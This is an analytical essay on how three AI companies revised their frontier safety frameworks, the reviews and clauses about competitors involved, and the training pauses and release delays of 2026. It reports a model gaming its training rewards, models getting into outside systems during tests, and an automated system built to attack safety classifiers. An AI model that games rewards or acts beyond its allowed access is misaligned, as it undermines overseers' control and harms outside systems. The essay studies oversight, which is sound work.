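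All these reviews were about current risk. They make Anthropic's factual statements somewhat easier to trust, because the company let outsiders examine its reasoning and those outsiders broadly accepted the results. But a reviewer can confirm that Claude is unlikely to sabotage anything without learning whether Anthropic used to test its models too often.

Reviewers have also had to accept limits. METR assessed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each could withdraw at any time and redact or anonymise its private information. METR explicitly mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific note.

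Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, allows more criticism. Anthropic must let its formal outside reviewers publish anything that is not confidential, including concerns about its conduct. Its Risk Reports must also cover past changes in its safeguards and any safety goals it missed. A reviewer of a complete report could therefore check some of the company's statements about its past.

The yearly outside review under version 3.4 still checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. It might catch another late evaluation, but it would not assess whether the schedule was sensible.

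Outside evaluators gained closer access to Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or study AI models. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

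As of early December, none of these embedded evaluators seems to have published a test of a company's lessons. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably verify the claim about three-month testing by checking old calendars and interviewing the people who ran the tests. They would find it much harder to establish why Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold back dangerous models. They would need drafts and messages exchanged by the company's leaders in 2025, which Anthropic would have good reasons to keep confidential.

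## Why did the three companies make similar revisions?

In the six months from 15 October 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made strikingly similar revisions. They had read each other's frameworks and consulted many of the same experts, and all three stood to gain from looser rules. If they had reached the same conclusion separately, that would be more convincing than one company reaching it alone, even if nobody could inspect their records. As it is, their agreement gives some support to what they say about testing, but very little to their decision to make allowances for competitors.

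### What the companies came to agree on

| Change | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less detail about which safeguards to use | October 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025, in part |
| More weight on overall judgement, less on fixed test scores | October 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Written arguments that safeguards are good enough | October 2024 | May 2024 for some models, February 2025 for every misuse threshold | April 2025 |
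| Looser testing schedule | October 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Self-replication no longer triggers stricter safeguards by itself | October 2024 | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Allowance for what competitors do | 2023 for extreme emergencies, October 2024 more broadly | February 2025 | April 2025 |

Google DeepMind's security rules illustrate the first change. The company's first framework listed particular measures for each level of security, such as tamper-resistant workstations. Version 2.0 adopted the general principles behind RAND's security levels but not RAND's lists of concrete measures.

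The agreement is incomplete. OpenAI describes most of its safeguards as examples, but it still requires particular security practices for models at High. It also sets in advance the automated test scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold, although its safety advisers then make a "holistic judgment" using all the evidence.

Anthropic comes first and OpenAI last in nearly every row, which is some evidence that the other two companies followed Anthropic. Each company made most of these changes in a single revision, so the order had to be much the same in every row, and the six rows are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Anthropic also did not lead on everything, since Google DeepMind was the first of the three to write about safety cases.

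### How each framework treats competitors

A company assessing how dangerous a model is may reasonably consider its marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to the risk that already exists. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers this approach generally sensible when the comparison is with a world without such models. But some companies now compare their models with what competitors have released, so a careless release by one company can give others a reason to relax. GovAI found signs of this in the frameworks of the three companies discussed here and in those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

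OpenAI has the most explicit clause. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger. It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the release has happened.
- It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
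- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this.

OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases lets it adjust its safeguards but not abandon them, and OpenAI separately promised to stop developing Critical models until it had specified suitable safeguards. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

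The fourth condition is still easy to meet if the other developer is careless enough. If, to use invented numbers, OpenAI normally wants to stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival stops only 40%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. The second condition should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

OpenAI may not need the clause. Its safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI did not attach the four conditions to those ordinary decisions.

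Google DeepMind began with a broader reservation. In version 2.0, it wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry uses them, and that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on" whether others adopted similar protocols. Seven months later, the company removed the statement about its own adoption but kept the one about safeguards. It also made competitors' models a factor in particular decisions.

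Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can conclude that releasing a model adds little risk because equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. It does not have to announce either decision or stay ahead of the other developer. However, for models that could speed up AI research or evade human control, it does not list competitors' models as a reason to accept weaker safeguards on their use.

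Anthropic's 2024 exception was similar to OpenAI's later clause. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor was already creating a serious risk, its own contribution to that risk would be small. When Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations to the industry in 2026, it made a few promises that apply only if competitors behave well or are far behind, instead of promises with an exception for when competitors create risk.

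Two of these are the promises to delay described earlier. They cover only models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning they cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help people make biological weapons would not trigger them unless it also crossed that threshold. Anthropic's third promise, which neither of the other companies makes, is to make a significant effort to catch up if a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would not necessarily delay a model while it caught up.

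| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How competitors matter | Weak safeguards elsewhere can lower its requirements | Other models are one factor in judging added risk | Strong safeguards elsewhere, or a clear lead, can oblige it to wait |
| If it lacks good evidence about them | Its usual requirements stay in force | It uses its judgement | It does not have to wait |
| Must it tell the public? | Yes | No | Yes, if the industry's risk is high and it relies partly on the comparison |
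| Stated minimum | More protection than the other developer | None | Its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons |
| Who approves | OpenAI's leadership, which the board can overrule | An internal governance body | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the comparison plays a major role |

All three companies start from the premise that one careful developer cannot make the world safe. The rules they based on it differ most when evidence about competitors is poor, which Karnofsky expects to be the usual situation. In that situation, OpenAI's clause is the strictest and Anthropic's promises require the least, so the premise alone cannot explain why Anthropic chose its rule.

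### Did they separately discover the same facts?

The explanation most favourable to the companies is that each used its framework and encountered the same problems. Some of their lessons fit this explanation well because only one company reported them, so it could not have taken them from the others' published accounts. Only OpenAI criticised its earlier way of judging safeguards, and only Anthropic complained about testing every three months.

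Google DeepMind dropped its own three-month interval less than four months after Anthropic explained what was wrong with that schedule. It gave no reason for the change. It may have run into the same problems itself or read about Anthropic's, so outsiders cannot count the change as a second, independent discovery of those problems.

Self-replication is harder to interpret, because the companies reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Anthropic said the danger was too small to need ASL-3, Google DeepMind said another section covered most of it, and OpenAI said nobody understood it well enough yet. The companies could have arrived at these reasons through separate investigations, or they could all have wanted to drop an awkward threshold, especially once one of them had shown that it could be done.

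The companies' disagreements are some of the best evidence that they were thinking for themselves rather than simply copying a leader. In March 2025, Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework two weeks later, mainly because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

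### Shared advisers and borrowed ideas

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways that organisations in the same field become alike. Governments and others with power over organisations can force them to conform, professionals with similar training and contacts carry the same ideas from one organisation to another, and organisations that are unsure what works copy those that seem successful. A practice can spread in these ways because it makes organisations look legitimate, even if it doesn't make them work better.

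AI developers were unsure what would work, and they had many contacts in common. METR proposed the original idea, and Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy in the spirit of that proposal. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Anthropic said that conversations there had helped it decide which dangers to prioritise, and OpenAI lists the forum among its sources of feedback. Google DeepMind thanked METR, GovAI, Apollo Research, the UK AI Safety Institute and several others for their input on version 2.0 of its framework.

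People also moved between these organisations. Karnofsky worked with METR on the first proposal before he led Anthropic's rewrite. Some of the outside assessments also come from this network, since both GovAI and METR have advised a company whose framework they later analysed.

OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Anthropic had described its own approach as "exportable" and hoped that other companies would use it as a prototype.

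Anthropic may have taken ideas from Google DeepMind too. Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole a year before Anthropic divided its policy along similar lines. Both companies recommend roughly the same RAND security level, SL4, for models that can automate AI research, and both say the rest of the industry must adopt it too. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for such models included the phrase "at a competitive cost", and Anthropic later included "at competitive costs" in its own threshold. But Campos had suggested in 2023 that companies publish separate accounts of what they would do and what would be enough, so both companies may have got the idea of separating the two from someone else.

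Publication dates show only which companies could have copied a finished document, so they don't rule out influence through earlier conversations. Anthropic could not have read Google DeepMind's version 2.0 in October 2024, but staff from the two companies could have discussed the same problem at a meeting months earlier.

METR (2025) has also released a template safety framework that any developer can copy. It is based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on METR's survey of existing frameworks. A company that followed the template would increase the apparent agreement among developers without contributing any experience of its own.

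Borrowing can still be a kind of learning, because a company can avoid repeating a rival's mistake after reading about it. OpenAI also had good reason to adopt a report that made its leaders look at all the evidence. But if OpenAI introduced the report because Anthropic had, its decision is only weak evidence that its old process had failed.

### Competitive pressure

Competition explains the clauses about competitors better than any other item on the list. A company that fears losing customers has an obvious reason to keep the option of relaxing its rules, and GovAI found similar provisions at companies with quite different businesses. Competition explains the written safety arguments much less well, since they create work and can delay a release.

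The dates fit this explanation, but they also fit a genuine change of mind. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones. Google DeepMind published its reservation about other developers two weeks later, and OpenAI published its clause in April. The release of R1 made it much more plausible that a company outside these voluntary arrangements could catch up, so the companies could have learned something from it. It also made each company keener not to fall behind, which could have given them a motive to loosen their rules.

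Anthropic widened its exception three months before R1 came out, so it must have had other reasons. METR and many others had described the danger of careless competitors in 2023.

Competition also cannot explain everything Google DeepMind did afterwards. It removed its statement about depending on others in September 2025 and adopted stricter security in April 2026, although competition had hardly eased. Either competition matters less than the sceptics think, or something else counteracted it.

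### The influence of governments

Law is the most likely explanation. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks, on 29 September, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. All three companies had made allowances for competitors by April 2025, so the final texts cannot have caused that change. But drafts of the EU code had been public since November 2024, so companies could see roughly what was coming.

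Governments had already influenced when companies published. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit and version 2.0 a week before the Paris one, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted. The Paris deadline is a more ordinary explanation for the date of version 2.0 than a sudden discovery or a wish to escape the old testing schedule.

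The EU's influence is clearest in Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which came out ten weeks after the code. The company replaced "powerful capabilities" with "high-impact capabilities", the term in the EU's AI Act, and began discussing "post-market monitoring" and criteria for accepting risk. It also added its threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers that the code requires companies to assess.

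Flynn and colleagues credited the new threshold to the company's own research, which may well have shaped it. But OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the code mattered too, since OpenAI evidently covers manipulation when a regulator asks it to. It had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework, yet its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as focused on specific regulatory obligations, has a section on levels of risk from harmful manipulation.

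Law is a poor explanation for most of the loosening. The EU code calls for measurable risk levels, yet Google DeepMind removed the figures from two of its thresholds shortly after the code came out. A risk level can be measurable without a number in its definition, but the code gave the company no reason to remove the numbers.

California's law might encourage vagueness in a different way, because a company that must comply with what it publishes has a reason to promise less. Anthropic published version 3.0 eight weeks after the law took effect. But Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite seven months before the governor signed the law, and Anthropic puts its legal obligations in separate documents. The law may have affected the wording of version 3.0, but it is very unlikely to have prompted the rewrite.

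### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose that each company reports that fixed tests work badly, and that one such report is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false. These numbers and those below are invented. Three independent reports would together favour the claim by:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1

Someone who began at even odds would now think the claim about 89% likely to be true. But if the second and third companies copied the first, they would have made the same report whether or not the claim was true, so their reports would add no evidence. The figure would stay at 2 to 1, and the same person should be only 67% confident.

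The truth is probably somewhere in between. Say a company that investigates for itself reports the problem two-thirds of the time if it is real and one-third of the time if it is not. Say also that the second and third companies each have a 50% chance of investigating and otherwise copy the first. The chance that a later company agrees is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 83%, if the problem is real, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 67%, if it is not. Each later report favours the claim by only 1.25 to 1, and all three together by:

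2 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 3.1 to 1

That would justify about 76% confidence. The second and third reports are still useful, but together they add less than one independent report would.

The clauses about competitors would be weak evidence of learning even if the three companies had written them independently. Almost any company would like the option of relaxing its rules when a rival does, whatever it had learned from running its framework. If each clause favours learning by only 1.1 to 1, three independent ones favour it by about 1.3 to 1, and each additional company with the same interest would add little.

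### Evidence from outside the group

Developers with fewer ties to the three companies could provide a better test of whether experience led to the similar revisions. METR found that xAI and the coding company Magic, unlike most developers, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum lists neither as a member. Their reliance on benchmarks is at most weak evidence against the view that experience alone teaches developers to prefer overall judgement, because both had much less experience of running a framework and Anthropic also started with fixed tests. The evidence for learning from experience would be much stronger if xAI later gave up its benchmarks and could show how they had failed.

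Chinese developers offer even less to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists dated frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These three may have unpublished internal rules, but the lack of listed frameworks suggests that building powerful models does not by itself lead a company to publish one, and that contacts, public expectations and law matter a good deal. Contacts and promises are not always enough either, since Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, and still has no framework listed.

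Older industries give the companies more support for their move away from detailed rules. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that Britain replace many of its detailed rules with general safety goals, and that each operator write a safety case for its platform. The inquiry had no stake in AI and reached its conclusion more than thirty years before these companies did. Anthropic says that safety cases, which other industries had already tested, inspired its 2024 revision.

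However, the companies borrowed only part of the idea. A British operator cannot run a platform until a regulator accepts its safety case, while AI developers mostly approve their own. The inquiry also did not propose letting an operator weaken its safeguards because a neighbouring platform had worse ones.

The American chemical industry is a closer comparison because it wrote its own rules. In 1988, four years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's main trade association required its members to adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than companies that had not joined, even though all the members had accepted the same principles.

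## What the companies did after revising their policies

The revisions gave all three companies more discretion, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had several occasions to use it. If the lessons behind the revisions were real, the companies should sometimes have held back even when doing so put them at a real disadvantage, and reported the safety goals they missed. If the lessons were excuses, the companies should mostly have used their discretion to go ahead. Their models would tend to fall just short of the thresholds, and the companies would quietly drop their hardest goals and pause only when pausing did them little harm or was unavoidable.

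Both explanations predict some caution after an embarrassing accident. Better evidence comes from cases where a company held back before anything had gone wrong, or accepted an inconvenient reading of its own rules when an easier one was available.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had run the tests over the previous few days and reached this conclusion only the night before. OpenAI requires safeguards at that level even during development, so it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every task in which the model acted as an agent.

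OpenAI took these steps when it only suspected that Astra had met the threshold, and did not confirm it until 1 September. A company looking for a way around its rule could have continued the work for those 25 days while it debated the test results. Mowshowitz had asked OpenAI in 2025 to treat a suspected High capability as High, and in this case OpenAI treated a suspected Critical capability as Critical.

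That summer, several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, found that their models had got into real outside systems during tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Much of the work on Astra also remained paused, though some training and testing that met the new rules continued.

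OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no overall figure. It did estimate that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Constantin writes that Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at the company, told reporters it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development for safety reasons. The framework only partly caused it. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to its own incident, but it had paused some research immediately after that incident, before reaching any conclusion about Astra. The restrictions on Astra are easier to trace to the framework, because Astra was not involved in the incident and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra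 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slower development as required by the framework.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. The changes it described were extra demands, such as stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company presented them as part of a general tightening of standards. The timing does look suspicious, because a company that wanted to escape the Critical threshold would be most eager to do so once a model had reached it. Until OpenAI publishes the new text, outsiders cannot tell whether it will keep the duty to protect Critical models during development, which had just become burdensome.

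OpenAI later released Astra with restrictions, which its framework allowed once the company judged its own safeguards sufficient. The threshold therefore delayed and restricted the release but did not prevent it.

It is also unclear who now maintains the framework. Constantin found the timing of the rewrite odd because OpenAI had reportedly disbanded the preparedness team, which was responsible for the document, though that report is disputed. If the company only moved the team's members to other safety groups, their work may have continued much as before. Someone at OpenAI was still willing to declare in August that a threshold might have been reached. The departures of senior safety staff are better documented. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

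### Anthropic's pauses before the autumn

Anthropic slowed some of its work months before the summer's incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview in February because the model had begun to find ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April the company paused all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and scoring systems its models train on) for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of them.

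That same month it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Around the same time, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards.

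These decisions are some of the best evidence that Anthropic uses its discretion to hold back. No public accident forced them, and the company did not describe most of the training changes until 31 August. But the decisions also served its business. Models trained on faulty tasks are probably less useful, and any company would want to protect its most valuable model from theft. By the time Anthropic gave its account, it also had good reason to want to look careful.

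Anthropic's statements in August were harder to reconcile. On 14 August, Axios reports, the company said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest 186-page report. On 31 August it disclosed that after the incidents it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. It told Axios that the pause gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which it tests models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the training had resumed by the time it disclosed the pause.

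The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic had paused only particular kinds of training, not all work on a model. But the partial pause was probably under way by 14 August, so people who read only the first statement would not have fully understood how worried the company was.

### Progress on Anthropic's Roadmap

Version 3.0 relies heavily on public safety goals, so how Anthropic treats them is a direct test of the revision. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of the goals it has met or dropped.

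| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Report finished on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
| Plan and cost a highly isolated research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | Mostly met, with little work on physical security |
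| Build a way to check which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automate attacks on its own weapons classifiers | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of misuse | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
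| Make many security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added |

The most impressive result is the early one. Anthropic built a system that looks for ways past its biological weapons classifiers, and compared it with people who had tried to do the same for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the human contests had lasted weeks or months. In February Anthropic was only moderately confident that it could do this, so it had not chosen a goal it was sure to meet.

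The postponed project also gives some support to the case for learning. Anthropic moved the deadline ten days before it was due, explaining that it wanted the same people to work on many smaller security improvements. Karnofsky had said that the old policy drew attention away from such work. The company also published an unwelcome finding, that isolated networks no longer looked feasible within one or two years.

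Anthropic's treatment of the constitution goal is more doubtful. The constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would work best. It admitted that it had not tested its safety arguments as extensively as intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the checks had found nothing that other reviews were missing.

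That may be a sensible way to save effort. But in August Anthropic had acknowledged that its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty training environments and that other faults escaped detection. Those faults mostly concerned cheating rather than open conflict with the constitution, so both findings can be right. Because its reviewers had missed faults before, Anthropic still had a reason to keep a second check, even one that had found nothing so far. Anthropic promises to avoid weakening its goals "because we simply can't execute", and outsiders cannot tell whether it did so here.

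Anthropic has been franker about a much larger failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it disclosed in a Risk Report that roughly 50,000 contractors had used its models without the usual blocks on biological weapons material. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, many without screening that could keep out a potential attacker.

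The classifiers are part of the ASL-3 safeguards, the firmest commitment left in Anthropic's policy. A company that wanted its new reports mainly for publicity would have been tempted to omit this disclosure or word it much more vaguely. The disclosure is weaker evidence on whether public goals work as well as binding promises, and the hardest goals on the Roadmap are not due until 2027.

### A threshold and three delays in November

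On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. On the eve of the listing, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). This was probably the same decision.

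Anthropic was cautious in deciding that the model met the threshold, since it could have waited for one that clearly qualified. This fits Karnofsky's account of the pressure that the old promise to pause had created. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold brings extra scrutiny and a promise to delay only in limited circumstances, so staff had less reason to resist concluding that the model met it.

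For the same reason, the admission was less damaging than it would have been a year earlier. Some investors may even have welcomed it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of telling potential investors that its competitive advantage was AI that could build itself. A company also risks being sued if it omits an important fact from a prospectus.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The delays affected different stages of a model's development, though news reports sometimes failed to distinguish them.

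| Delayed | Until when | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model | From November to January at the earliest | Smaller-scale research and development |
| General release of new frontier models | When its misuse classifiers are good enough | Access to all the models already on sale |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | After more testing and stronger monitoring | Limited internal use |

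Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January, Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He expected smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build frontier models to safety and security work.

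The pause in general releases has no fixed end. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that some launches had been pushed back. The automated attacks that Anthropic finished building in October may have helped reveal this weakness. If so, a Roadmap goal led fairly directly to costly restraint, but that is a guess.

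Customers kept the access they already had, including to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released to all users on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and which stayed on sale. The company also began a trial in which it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Version 3.0 similarly separates what Anthropic does from what it recommends for everyone, and critics can reasonably ask why the company does not do more of what it recommends.

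### Google DeepMind's record

There is much less evidence about Google DeepMind. It does not seem to have announced any pause in training or delay to a release in 2026 because a model had reached, or might have reached, one of its thresholds. Google had a similar occasion to slow down after its own incident that summer. Rojas notes that it kept updating its Gemini models throughout the year.

More than 1,100 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow the industry, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed the letter within hours.

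Google DeepMind's silence is only weak support for the prediction that a company will use its discretion to go ahead, because its models may not have reached a level that called for a pause, or it may have held a model back without telling anyone. Its April 2026 revision was the strictest recent change at any of the three companies. The best test of that revision would be the company's first decision about a model at one of the new Tracked Capability Levels, but Google DeepMind does not seem to have publicised such a decision.

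### Did the pauses contradict Karnofsky's forecast?

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would significantly pause or slow down unilaterally because of a policy like Anthropic's. A counterexample would be a company that paused or slowed down significantly, without an agreement among rivals, because of such a policy.

| Decision | Length | Known cost | Did the policy cause it? |
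|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August | Delayed research and expensive new controls | Largely |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Delayed training | Partly at most |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Delay to its largest run | Unclear |
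| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks | Delayed training | Apparently not |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | A later model, and over 100 staff moved | Apparently not |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Some later launches | Perhaps in part, since the policy promises strong classifiers |

The restrictions on Astra come closest to contradicting him. OpenAI had named the threshold in advance, concluded that Astra might have reached it, and limited work on the model. Anthropic, its closest rival, said at about the same time that its own models did not need a pause. But OpenAI never stopped work on Astra completely, and its stricter rules took effect alongside other measures that followed the summer's incident. Whether this was a significant slowdown depends largely on how long the biggest training run stayed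 on hold.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining meets the first two conditions better than the third. Six weeks is a long delay for a company that released new models in September, October and November. Amodei called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral", and said that they were first steps towards following the laws he was proposing. On his account, the policy did not require them. Karnofsky's forecast therefore still holds if read literally, though OpenAI has made it look less likely to hold than it did in February.

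OpenAI's conduct is a bigger problem for his wider argument that strict promises do little good at any company. OpenAI kept its rule for Critical models when it revised its framework in 2025, and the rule affected what the company did when a model reached the threshold. However, OpenAI could meet many of the new security requirements within weeks, whereas Anthropic's old promise might have required a pause of years. The Astra case therefore resembles Anthropic's success with jailbreak defences, where the standard was demanding but achievable. It gives companies a reason to keep firm rules of that kind.

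Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). That is not the reaction Karnofsky's warning about lone pauses might suggest, but it was only one morning's trading after a short delay, and investors might react very differently to an indefinite pause. The political climate had also changed. Johnson describes how a backlash against AI played a large part in a midterm election held less than a month earlier.

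The delay also casts doubt on Anthropic's earlier reasoning. In February, Kaplan argued that it would help no one if the company stopped training models. Amodei still thinks that stopping altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, but he now argues that the industry must slow down and that Anthropic can influence its rivals by example. If a six-week delay can influence rivals, Anthropic could presumably have kept a modest promise to delay in version 3.0 without ceasing to compete.

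### Other reasons to slow down

The summer's incidents explain most of the companies' pauses in August. Each company had to repair the systems that had failed and could hardly have run the same kinds of tests or training in the meantime. Incidents explain the November delays less well. Amodei said that no particular safety or security incident had prompted the decision on pretraining, though the summer had presumably made everyone at the company more cautious.

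Government pressure had also grown. In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Both companies were going through a voluntary federal review, and the Democrats, who had just won the House of Representatives, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A company in that position might slow down to avoid harsher treatment. It might also do so to strengthen its case for the rules it wants, and Amodei's essay was mostly a proposal for legislation.

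A stock-market listing could make a company more or less willing to pause. Before a share sale, investors may worry about a delay to the next product, but they may worry even more about a scandal. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when they disclosed their August pauses, so neither thought that a short pause would ruin its prospects. Anthropic's November announcement was less costly because the company had already sold its shares, though it may have decided on the delay before or after the sale.

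Pressure from employees and critics probably mattered at both companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day of its listing, and prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before. Amodei sees reputation as a way to improve the industry. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it.

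The restraint is no less real for having such motives, but it is weaker evidence about the lessons behind the revised policies. A company might slow down in response to staff or regulators even if it had learned nothing from running its framework. Anthropic's quiet changes in the spring and OpenAI's decision to act on a suspicion about Astra are harder to explain by such motives than the announcements that followed.

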